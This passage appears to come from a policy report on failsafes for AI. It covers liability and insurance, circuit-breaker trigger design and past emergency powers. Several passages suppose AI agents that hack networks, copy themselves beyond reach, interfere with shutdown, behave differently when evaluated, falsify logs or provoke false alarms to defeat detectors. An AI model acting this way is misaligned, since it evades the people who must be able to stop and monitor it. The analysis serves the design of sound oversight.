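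The first three layers add up to about $16.3 billion. Owners pay into the pool only after an accident exhausts the private insurance, an arrangement the Congressional Research Service (2025) calls industry self-insurance. NRC's *Nuclear Insurance* says that a federal court must approve a plan for distributing the money once payments exceed 15% of the pool.

Every owner may have to pay for an accident at someone else's plant, so each has a reason to care how the others run theirs. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American operators set up an institute that inspects its members' plants, although fear of stricter regulation and public hostility probably motivated them more than the pool did. During that emergency, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area.

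Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes adapting this model to AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for certain critical incidents, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. The cap would be well above what a developer could be expected to pay from its own assets. Developers would also be the only companies liable, which would reduce litigation and make the risk easier to insure.

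A cap brings back part of the problem the scheme is meant to solve, because a company has no financial reason to prevent losses above the cap. The nuclear scheme's $16.3 billion would cover about 3% of a $500 billion disaster, leaving the rest to victims and taxpayers. There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors to share the cost. Five developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise $15 billion, and a disaster that turned the public against AI could ruin several of them at once. Making only developers liable would also give a bank or hospital less reason to use the developers' models carefully.

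### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The text adopted by the Council of the EU counts software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive treats AI developers as manufacturers. A victim must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless.

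Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technical complexity of an AI system still makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the victim may only have to show that one was likely. A developer can't avoid liability through its terms of service, and national law can't cap what it owes. The developer remains responsible for defects that later updates introduce. But it has a defence if the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect, which could matter a great deal for a new kind of AI failure.

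The directive has large gaps as a societal failsafe. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that under these rules, a company selling an agent under its own brand would not owe compensation for money the agent lost. Hugging Face couldn't have used the directive in July, because it is a company and the research model had never reached the market. Open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is also exempt.

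A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for people and companies to sue over an AI system when somebody was at fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The incidents of 2026 revived the debate. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October, and that one of them wants it to cover testing and development. Centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

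### American law and the first lawsuits

In the United States, most claims over AI depend on state law. California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't give victims a new right to sue. Another California law, in force since January 2026, stops developers and users from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

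Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. Neither attempt abolished ordinary negligence claims, but Congress could write a broader law that did. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to extend liability. Their AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on 1 October 2026, would make a company liable if its AI agents broke into someone else's computers.

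The Hugging Face break-in has become an early test of developer liability. TechSpot reported in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) that Hugging Face's chief executive wanted $100 million in computing power rather than a lawsuit. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that by late September OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks. California sued the company on 16 November. These cases may show whether a developer has to pay for an intrusion that none of its staff intended. They won't test the judgment-proof problem unless the damages approach what OpenAI can afford.

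California knew whom to sue, but victims of the AI agent that Lopez (2026) imagines in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* might not. The agent has copied itself to a rented server and pays its bills from a digital wallet that only it controls. If nobody can trace it to a developer or owner, a victim has no defendant. Lopez, who runs the AI Rights Institute, acknowledges that nobody has documented such an agent.

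A known defendant may also run out of money. The chatbot company Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits from families who blamed its product for harm to their children, including suicides. Kahn noted in October that the company had filed for bankruptcy. He did not link the filing to the lawsuits, but people with unpaid claims against a bankrupt company generally have to wait with other creditors for whatever money remains.

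### Insurers pull back

Many businesses may have less insurance cover for AI failures than they think. According to Trout, insurance brokers in 2025 generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI failures seen by then. But those policies almost certainly excluded warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so a blackout caused by an AI system would probably have been uninsured.

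Since then, American insurers have increasingly excluded AI itself. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of these exclusions in force by August and no replacement coverage from fully state-regulated insurers. By November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, warned brokers that most of their clients hadn't checked their policies for them. Some British insurers have instead begun covering AI explicitly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

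Supporters of insurance as a safeguard can reply that an insurer's refusal to cover a system might keep it from being used. Trout describes general liability and cyber insurance as practically a prerequisite for AI developers that sell to large companies. The law can strengthen this effect. For example, California requires companies that test or operate driverless cars to show $5 million in insurance, a bond or their own funds. A small company that no insurer would accept could therefore have to keep its cars off the road, although Waymo's owner, Alphabet, could easily provide the money itself.

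After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers gave airlines a week's notice that they were cancelling most cover for damage on the ground from war and terrorism. Many airlines could not have flown without it, so governments provided the cover. Insurers can evidently bring an industry close to a halt within days, but a government may step in if it considers the industry essential. AI companies that supply hospitals and armed forces could expect similar help.

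### How liability does on the six tests

Courts and most insurers are *independent* of the developer, although they depend on its records to establish what happened. The *trigger and decider* are fairly clear after an accident, when a victim sues and a judge or jury decides. An insurer can act earlier, but by its own commercial standards, which the public may never see. Liability has *reach* only over people a court can identify and whose assets it can seize. That leaves out untraceable agents and many users of open-weight models. Strict liability for the developers of those models would give victims someone to sue, but Kahn warns it could also curtail open-source development.

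Compensation fails the test of *speed*. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, and a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994. The Supreme Court did not settle the amount until 2008, when it cut the award to about $500 million. Liability can influence a developer before an accident and compensate victims afterwards, but it can't stop an AI agent that is already breaking into hospital computer systems. Liability could make a shutdown order more effective, since a company that ignored the order might owe its victims far more than the fine.

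Liability and insurance have milder *side effects* than a power cut, and a legislature can repeal a bad liability rule. But large damages awards could drive useful companies out of business, and broad insurance exclusions could leave a clinic without cover for software that helps its patients.

*Proof by testing* is possible for insurance payouts. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, already has its members estimate their losses in set disaster scenarios, including cyberattacks. A regulator could add one in which a fault in a widely used AI model affects thousands of businesses on the same day. Suppose an insurer has sold 2,000 policies that each pay up to $5 million, and plans for 1% of customers to claim the full amount in a normal year, for a total of $100 million. If the shared fault led 40% of them to claim the full amount, the insurer would owe $4 billion. The regulator could check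 whether the insurer had the reserves to pay, and whether exclusions would leave the customers with nothing.

A regulator could test whether insurance encourages developers to take a particular precaution, such as independent monitoring of their agents, by asking insurers to quote a price for the same developer with and without it. If the two quotes were almost identical, insurance would be giving the developer little reason to pay for the monitoring.

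## What should trigger a failsafe?

A failsafe that can stop an AI system in the middle of an attack, which liability can't do, needs a trigger, and lawmakers can choose among three designs. An *automatic* trigger starts the failsafe when a measurement crosses a threshold, just as a hospital generator starts when the mains voltage drops. With a *discretionary* trigger, an official looks at the evidence and decides, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. A *mixed* trigger starts a temporary failsafe when a measurement crosses a threshold, and the failsafe lapses unless somebody with authority confirms it.

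### Stock-market circuit breakers

Stock exchanges have used automatic triggers since 1988 and have had to redesign them several times. Market-wide circuit breakers halt trading in all shares when an index falls by a set amount in a day. US exchanges adopted them after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6%. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by exchanges and trading firms, recounts the history.

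The first thresholds for halting stock trading were falls of 250 and 400 points, which were about 12% and 19% of the index at the time. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges had raised the lower threshold to 350 points by October 1997, when the breaker first halted trading, but that was a fall of only 4.54%. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed after half an hour, prices dropped another 200 points, and the second threshold closed the market for the day. The consensus afterwards was that the thresholds were too low, and their closeness may have added to the selling.

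In 1998 the stock exchanges switched their circuit-breaker thresholds to percentages, choosing falls of 10, 20 and 30%. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 didn't reach the lowest of these. The Dow fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., then recovered within minutes. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have stopped trading, because the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30. The futures exchange had a separate automatic breaker, which paused trading in its main S&P 500 contract for five seconds at about 2:45, roughly when the slide ended and sooner than any official could have made the decision.

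The current US thresholds date from the redesign that followed. They are falls of 7, 13 and 20% from the previous day's close in the S&P 500, a broader index. A fall of 7 or 13% halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens after 3:25 p.m., and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Individual shares also got their own limits.

The 7% threshold halted trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. On 16 March the index crossed it one second after the market opened. Software stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities each time, but the futures exchange didn't receive the automatic signal. Its staff heard about each halt on a conference call and stopped trading manually about a minute later. About 4,400 futures contracts were traded during those delays.

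The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm, but its members run the exchanges or trade on them, and nobody can observe what the market would have done without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but purchases of the hardest-hit shares also increased. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT Sloan, found no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning before the halts and thinks it would probably have been fine without them.

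### Selling before the halt

People may act differently when they can see a trigger coming. Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares, and their selling can push the market into the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen and three co-authors modeled a market with and without a circuit breaker, and found that prices became more volatile as they approached the breaker's threshold. Trades in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020 broadly fitted that prediction.

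Other evidence from March 2020 suggests that the effect is weak or absent at the present US thresholds. The S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March and turned back before reaching the 7% threshold. Five days later it fell 12.18%, short of the 13% threshold. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The disagreement is hard to settle because there were only four halts, and because markets are volatile on bad days with or without a breaker, which makes the effect of a threshold difficult to isolate.

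China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index hit the first threshold. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes investors rushing to sell before a full-day halt locked them in. When trading resumed, the index took seven minutes to reach the second threshold.

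The same thing happened three days later, and trading ended for the day after half an hour. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, conceding that it had amplified volatility, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT (2016). A spokesman quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets* denied that it was the main reason for the slump. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, find that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. Researchers still disagree about whether China had a magnet effect, but its thresholds were low and close together, which repeated the American mistake of 1997.

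Chen recommends setting thresholds according to how much a market normally moves, and South Korea's circuit breaker may need that adjustment. Its steps are falls of 8, 15 and 20%, and July's halt came only after the loss had lasted more than a minute, which filters out momentary errors, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). Even so, a technology sell-off on 6 November set off the country's tenth halt of the year, as The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports. By comparison, the American circuit breaker halted trading only once between 1988 and the start of 2020.

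An AI trigger could have a magnet effect too. A developer whose model was close to a threshold might hurry to finish a training run, or customers might rush to download what they could before an order took effect. A large gap between a mild first step and a full shutdown would give them less reason to hurry. Fixed thresholds would also go out of date, as stock-market triggers set in Dow points did. Inflation will make the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million in damage lower in real terms in ten years than it is now.

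### When most alarms are false

Everyone can check a stock index, but any detector of AI emergencies will make mistakes. Suppose a real emergency occurs in one week out of 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of real emergencies but also sounds in 1% of the other weeks. Over 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, it will average about ten false alarms and 0.95 real ones, so only about 9% of its alarms will be real.

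It can still be right to act on every one of them. Let C be the cost of a needless shutdown, and L the net loss that a needed shutdown avoids, after subtracting what the shutdown itself costs. If the chance that an emergency is real is *p*, acting gains *p* × L on average and wastes (1 − *p*) × C. Acting therefore pays when

*p* > C / (C + L).

With C at $10 billion and L at $1 trillion, the right-hand side is 10/1,010, or about 1%. The 9% chance that an alarm is real is well above that. Acting on every alarm over the 1,000 weeks would cost about $100 billion in needless shutdowns and avoid an average of $950 billion in losses.

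The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If a needed shutdown prevented only $100 billion in losses, the threshold would rise to 9.1%, and an alarm with an 8.7% chance of being real would fall just short. If emergencies came once in 10,000 weeks instead of 1,000, about 0.94% of alarms would be real, which is just too few to justify a shutdown even with $1 trillion at stake. The formula also assumes that a shutdown works, so officials who doubt that it would stop the system should use a smaller L.

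Many more false alarms are acceptable when responding to them does little harm. Around the 2000s, roughly three quarters of US tornado warnings were false, but issuing them still made sense because taking shelter requires little time or effort. By contrast, Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for shutting down power and production across whole regions, because a false alarm could itself be catastrophic.

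### Why officials may still wait

C and L don't measure what the officials who decide personally stand to gain or lose. If they expect as much blame for a needless shutdown as for a missed emergency, then C equals L for their careers, and under the formula they would wait until the chance of a real emergency exceeds 50%. They would not act on an alarm with a 9% chance of being real. Their incentives may favor waiting even more strongly, since a needless shutdown leaves hospitals and businesses with costs they can add up, and after a successful one the company can insist that nothing would have happened anyway.

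Repeated false alarms also make people less likely to trust later ones. With the detector in the example, there is a 63% chance that the first five alarms are all false. An official who followed the formula perfectly could therefore spend $50 billion on shutdowns that prevented nothing, and would find it harder to get support for a sixth. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found evidence of this loss of trust in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false.

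People may also disagree about whether there is an emergency. In June, Anthropic and the government drew opposite conclusions from a report of one jailbreak. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, so there may be no single day when the evidence becomes decisive. The most drastic measures need extremely high confidence that the threat is real, and Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone could reach that confidence quickly.

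A capable AI system could deliberately make the evidence less reliable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite research in which AI systems changed their behaviour when they detected that they were being evaluated. Suppose a system that hides its activity cuts the share of emergencies the detector catches from 95% to 20%. About 2% of alarms would then be real, which is still above the 1% threshold, so officials should still act on an alarm. But the detector would miss four emergencies out of five, and officials who had tested it only on systems that hide their activity poorly would be too reassured by its silence.

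### What could be measured for AI

| Signal | When it appears | Main weakness as a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability found in testing | Possibly before release | It shows what a system could do, which may never happen |
| Interference with a shutdown | When somebody next tries to stop the system | A system may interfere just to finish a harmless task |
| Unauthorised copy running | After the escape, perhaps before serious harm | Outsiders may not see it, and there may be other copies |
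| Deaths or damage | After the harm has begun | Investigators may need days to trace the cause |

Deaths and damage are the easiest signals for outsiders to confirm, but they help only if the harm builds up slowly. Ten deaths would be an early warning of a disaster that was going to kill thousands over a month, but would come too late if all the deaths happened within an hour. Tracing the cause also takes time, as it did after the Hugging Face break-in.

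An unauthorised copy is a better trigger if somebody can detect it. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape when a system operates independently but still relies on computers that people can identify, because it has not yet set up backups elsewhere. An automatic response would be most valuable then. A cloud company that found a frontier model's weights on a customer's machines without permission could disconnect those machines from the network immediately and investigate afterwards. There is less room for dispute because the file can be compared with the developer's, though an altered copy might not match.

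How early people detect an AI system interfering with shutdown depends on how often they try to stop it. Operators could briefly pause each agent at random times and record whether it complied, which would give them regular readings before they needed a real shutdown. One refusal would justify stopping that agent and checking others that run on the same model. It shouldn't set off a national emergency, because the wording of instructions has strongly affected the results in experiments.

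Capability tests can give the longest warning, but their results may change abruptly. The Astra models consistently broke into Zero Energy, a simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol had never breached, so a regulator waiting for a success rate of 20% or 50% would have seen no intermediate result. Test results are also better suited to triggering preparation, because they don't show that anyone is in danger yet. Officials could delay a release, limit who has access, or tell utilities to check their backups. These steps cost far less than $10 billion, so the formula supports taking them on much weaker evidence.

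### A pause that lapses

A mixed trigger makes it cheaper to respond to a false alarm. Suppose the detector in the example starts a one-day pause that costs $500 million, during which reviewers decide whether to order the full $10 billion shutdown. Suppose also that the reviewers are as accurate as the detector and make mistakes independently of it. Over the 1,000 weeks, the ten or so false alarms would cost about $5 billion in pauses. The reviewers would wrongly confirm 1% of them, adding an average of $1 billion. Ordering the full shutdown after every false alarm would cost about $100 billion.

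The reviewers would also dismiss 5% of the real alarms, at an average cost of $47.5 billion. The mixed design is still better by about $46 billion, and 90% of the shutdowns the reviewers confirmed would be justified, which should make officials more willing to order one.

The advantage depends on the reviewers having independent evidence. If they looked only at the logs that set off the detector, they would tend to repeat its mistakes, and a system that had falsified the logs would fool them too. A cloud provider's network records or a victim's account would be a better check. The pause also has to prevent harm while it lasts, which it won't do if copies of the system are already running elsewhere.

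A pause that expires automatically suits the accidents for which Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, since cutting the connection usually ends the problem and operators can quickly reconnect. If a system resists, Gruetzemacher wants each step to stay in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. A pause that expires automatically could help in the first hours of such a case, but it could be dangerous if it ended while people were still investigating.

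### Setting it off on purpose

If a trigger can shut down AI systems that hospitals and banks depend on, somebody may want to set it off. A criminal group could fake an incident and demand money to stop. A foreign government might find it easier to provoke a shutdown than to attack each hospital. A company could exaggerate a flaw in a rival's model. The June suspension followed from a single report, although nobody has shown that Amazon's researchers acted in bad faith. A government could target a company it disliked by choosing a measurement that the company was bound to fail. An AI system could cause false alarms until people stopped believing them, or get officials to switch off the AI that was defending a network against it.

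Markets have long had to deal with manipulation. According to US authorities, on the day of the flash crash the London trader Navinder Sarao placed large orders he intended to cancel, to create a false impression of selling pressure. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing, as this practice is known. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group preferred an index of 500 companies as its trigger partly because the price of a single product can jump during a temporary imbalance between buyers and sellers. It also wanted another organisation to calculate the index independently, as a backup.

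Many nuclear reactors shut down automatically when two out of four sensors agree, so a single faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. An AI trigger could similarly require two kinds of evidence from different organisations, such as a developer's alert and unusual traffic at a cloud provider.

Human approval can work the same way. Suppose each of three officials has an 80% chance of answering within an hour. If all three must sign an order, the chance that they do so within the hour is only 51%. If any two are enough, the chance is 90%, and one corrupt or deceived official still can't issue the order alone. The officials should belong to different institutions, because three people who answer to the same minister may all sign on that minister's instructions.

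Protecting a failsafe against failure can expose it to misuse. Gruetzemacher argues that an AI system should disconnect by default if somebody compromises its circuit breaker. This stops the system from escaping shutdown by disabling the breaker, but it also lets anyone who can damage the breaker cause a shutdown. Similarly, a vandal can stop a train by cutting its brake hose. Disconnection by default is therefore sensible for a single experimental agent but risky for a model that thousands of hospitals use, unless the hospitals have a fallback.

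Quick review limits the damage from an order that should never have been issued. A judge could examine the evidence in private within two or three days, while the order stayed in force, and officials could publish their reasons once it was safe. An innocent company would lose days of business instead of months. The evidence would also be on record, which would make a rival more afraid to fake it.

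Time limits are harder to get right, because a system that resists could behave well until the order expired. If officials let an order lapse, the law could let the company run its model again, but with restricted network access and close monitoring for a fixed period. Gruetzemacher suggests a similar step, restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnostics after an incident. Officials who wanted to keep the model off for longer would need new evidence and a judge's approval.

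## Have past emergency powers been used in time?

A well-designed trigger gives officials a reason to act, but they can still hesitate, or keep an emergency power after the danger has passed. Officials in public health, aviation and foreign policy have held such powers for decades, and inquiry reports and official records show how they used them.

| Case | First credible warning | Decision | Delay | Who decided | When it ended |
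|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola | 23 March 2014: the World Health Organization (WHO) reports an outbreak in Guinea | 8 August 2014: international emergency | 138 days | WHO's director-general | 29 March 2016 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019: WHO learns of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan | 30 January 2020: international emergency | 30 days | WHO's director-general | 5 May 2023 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 29 October 2018: first crash | 13 March 2019: US grounding | 135 days | Acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 18 November 2020 |
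| 11 September attacks | About 8:25 am: controllers in Boston recognise a hijacking | About 9:45 am: order to land all civil aircraft | About 80 minutes | Operations manager at the FAA's command centre | 13 September 2001 |
| Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | 30 January 2020: WHO declares the COVID-19 emergency | Never used; lockdown rules under another act on 26 March | 56 days, for the other act | Health secretary | 4 July 2020, for the first lockdown rules |
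| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act, first use | 4 November 1979: militants seize the US embassy in Tehran | 14 November 1979: Iranian assets frozen | 10 days | President | Renewed every year through 2025 |

The delays depend on which warning counts as the first credible one, and that is easier to pick in hindsight. The FAA's delay of 135 days falls to 100 if counted from the agency's own risk estimate in December 2018, and to three if counted from the second crash.

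### Ebola and COVID-19

Under the International Health Regulations, which bind all WHO members, the director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting an expert committee. The declaration serves as a warning and comes with recommendations, but it doesn't let WHO close a border or quarantine anyone.

The West African Ebola outbreak began in 2013 and killed more than 11,000 people. Ashish Jha, a Harvard professor of medicine, said that people at WHO knew by spring 2014 that the outbreak was getting out of control (Harvard Gazette, *An indictment of Ebola response*, 2015). WHO called the outbreak "unprecedented" at a press conference that April but did not declare an emergency until August. Nine months later, an outside panel still could not tell why warnings between May and July had produced no adequate response (Medical Xpress, *Experts denounce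 WHO's slow Ebola response*, 2015).

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel's final report (2015) gives several reasons for WHO's delay in declaring an emergency. Experienced staff at headquarters and in the field had sent warnings, but these either never reached senior leaders or failed to convince them. Governments in some affected countries denied cases at first. WHO's leaders worried about challenging those governments and damaging their economies, and they remembered the criticism WHO had received for declaring an emergency over swine flu. They also had no option between declaring a full emergency and declaring none.

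The worry about trade turned out to be justified. More than 40 countries imposed restrictions that went beyond WHO's recommendations, which made it harder to get staff and supplies where they were needed. So declaring an emergency did harm Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. That helps to explain the delay but doesn't excuse it, and the panel called it unjustifiable. WHO had the legal power it needed, and Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) argues that it failed to use it.

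WHO moved faster on COVID-19. It learned of the Wuhan cases on 31 December 2019 by three separate routes, one of them an automated system that scans news reports, and alerted all governments on 5 January. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend a declaration. The director-general then travelled to China. He declared an emergency on 30 January, after the committee met again and recommended it. By then there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) concludes that the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January, so the committee's hesitation delayed the declaration by about eight days.

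Governments then lost far more time than WHO had. Most did little until March, and the panel calls February 2020 "a lost month". It says governments delayed because they did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed less damaging than acting while the consequences were uncertain. Many took notice only on 11 March, when WHO began to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal meaning in the regulations. By then there were 118,000 reported cases. Countries that had lived through the 2003 SARS outbreak generally did better, because they had already set up agencies and chains of command for future outbreaks.

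The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response also said that WHO should have told countries in early January to assume that the virus spread between people unless evidence showed otherwise. WHO instead based its advice on the balance of the evidence, as its rules encouraged. A regulator that waited for proof that an AI agent had copied itself would lose time in the same way.

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel recommended an intermediate alert, which would have let WHO raise the alarm before it was sure. WHO's regulations still had no such level when COVID-19 arrived. In 2024, member states added a second level, the "pandemic emergency", but put it above the existing one.

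### The 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. Most 737 MAX pilots did not know MCAS existed. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond to such movements. The directive didn't mention MCAS, because an FAA manager had removed the reference.

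In December, FAA staff estimated that if nobody fixed the software, a fleet growing to 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths in 30 years. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* treats the FAA's decision to keep the aircraft flying after this estimate as gambling with the public's safety. The estimate looks less alarming over a few months, because it implies roughly one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, seven months later. Even at its March size of 387 aircraft, the fleet would accumulate only about 226 aircraft-years in that time. On those figures, the chance of another crash before the fix was about 2%.

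The weak point was the assumption that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the FAA. If ten pilots in 100 had failed instead of one, the chance of a crash before the fix would have been about 20%. Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft.

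Senior FAA officials had settled on another explanation for the Lion Air crash. On 14 February 2019, Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, described it to congressmen as a one-off and blamed the pilots. He later told investigators he did not know the details of the December estimate. On 10 March, less than a month after the briefing, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

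China, Britain, Australia and several other countries had grounded the aircraft by 12 March. The FAA had more information than they did, but said that evening that its data gave no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft the next day, after satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site pointed to a link between the two accidents. The FAA had certified the aircraft and would have had to admit its own mistake, whereas foreign regulators had less at stake.

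The committee's Democratic majority wrote its harsh report, as Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* notes. The FAA's later head, Stephen Dickson, defended the agency by testifying that it had not known the root cause of the first crash, the Lion Air accident. But he conceded in written answers that the FAA had known after the accident that a faulty sensor had set off MCAS. The agency let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, 20 months after the grounding, once Boeing had redesigned the software.

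### Landing 4,500 aircraft

On 11 September 2001, Ben Sliney was working his first day as national operations manager at the FAA's command centre in Virginia. Hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center at 8:46 and 9:03. The FAA stopped departures around Boston and New York and along most of the East Coast, and at about 9:25 Sliney extended the ban to the whole country. At 9:42 the command centre learned from television that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon. Within minutes Sliney ordered all of the about 4,500 civil aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport, and they all landed without an accident.

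Nobody had given such an order before, but only part of it was improvised. Sliney told the 9/11 Commission (2004) that the national ban on take-offs was "a natural extension" of the regional ones. Command centre staff stop departures to particular airports almost every day because of bad weather or congestion. The order to land went beyond this practice. Supervisors and specialists in the room suggested it while looking for something more to do, and the Pentagon crash prompted the decision to issue it.

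Sliney could give the order alone because his job was to run the national airspace safely, and nobody had told him this power had a limit. When a commissioner suggested the decisions had not been his to make, Sliney said, "I believed I had the authority." Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy head that day, agreed, and added that officials at the Department of Transportation were reaching the same conclusion at about the same time. If Belger had disagreed, Sliney could not have cited a written rule for landing the whole fleet, so the order depended on his judgement and on superiors who backed him afterwards.

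The FAA was slow that morning whenever a message had to go up through headquarters. At 9:16 a manager in Boston asked the command centre to warn all pilots to secure their cockpits. The request never reached Sliney, and hijackers took over United Airlines flight 93 at 9:28. The military did not hear about the hijacking until 10:07, after the plane had crashed in Pennsylvania. FAA staff had practised for hijackings every year, but their protocol assumed that the hijackers would land and negotiate.

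Nearly three years later, the agency still had not made everyone's authority clear. In 2004 Sliney was working in New York when an unidentified aircraft flew towards the city at 300 knots. An officer at the air defence command asked Sliney whether he was requesting military intervention. Sliney did not know whether he could request it, and by the time he had an answer, the aircraft, which was on a civilian photography flight, had passed Manhattan.

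Airlines began flying again on 13 September. Although the shutdown was short, Congress soon set aside $5 billion to compensate airlines for it and for the losses that followed.

### The British power that nobody used

British governments used to declare emergencies fairly freely. They did so twelve times under a 1920 law, always because of strikes, and the last time was in 1973. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act replaced that law in 2004. The Covid-19 pandemic looked like the kind of emergency Part 2 was meant for.

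Ministers imposed the first English lockdown under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, not the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. They also drafted the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in six days. Jacob Rees-Mogg, who managed the government's business in the House of Commons, said ministers had known about the problem too early for it to count as an emergency under the 2004 act. Parliament was also sitting and could legislate within a week, so a court might have ruled that ministers had not met the act's requirement that existing law be too slow or too weak.

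The 2004 act would also have been less convenient, because it gives ministers only seven days to win Parliament's approval. Under the urgent procedure of the 1984 act, a minister can make rules first and get Parliament's approval within 28 days, not counting recesses. The health secretary signed the lockdown rules on 26 March 2020, and the Commons first debated them on 4 May. Jonathan Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, argued that ministers had avoided the 2004 act because it would have given Parliament more control over them. His explanation and the official one could both be true, since the act's strict test and the closer scrutiny each made it less attractive than the alternatives.

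The choice of law probably caused little delay. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, announced the lockdown on 23 March, and the regulations followed three days later. The longer delay came before the announcement. In November 2025 Britain's public inquiry cited modelling which suggested that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. A better emergency law would have prevented those deaths only if ministers had been willing to use it sooner.

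The same could happen to an AI law. If legislators put strict limits on a new shutdown power but leave a looser power in force, officials in a hurry are likely to use the looser one. The US Commerce Department did something similar in June 2026 when it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models, although it had no stricter power to avoid.

### An emergency law in constant use

American presidents have had the opposite habit with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. President Carter first used it ten days after militants took hostages at the US embassy in Tehran, on the day Iran threatened to withdraw its money from American banks. He acted quickly, and the frozen assets helped secure the hostages' release in January 1981, but presidents have kept renewing the emergency ever since.

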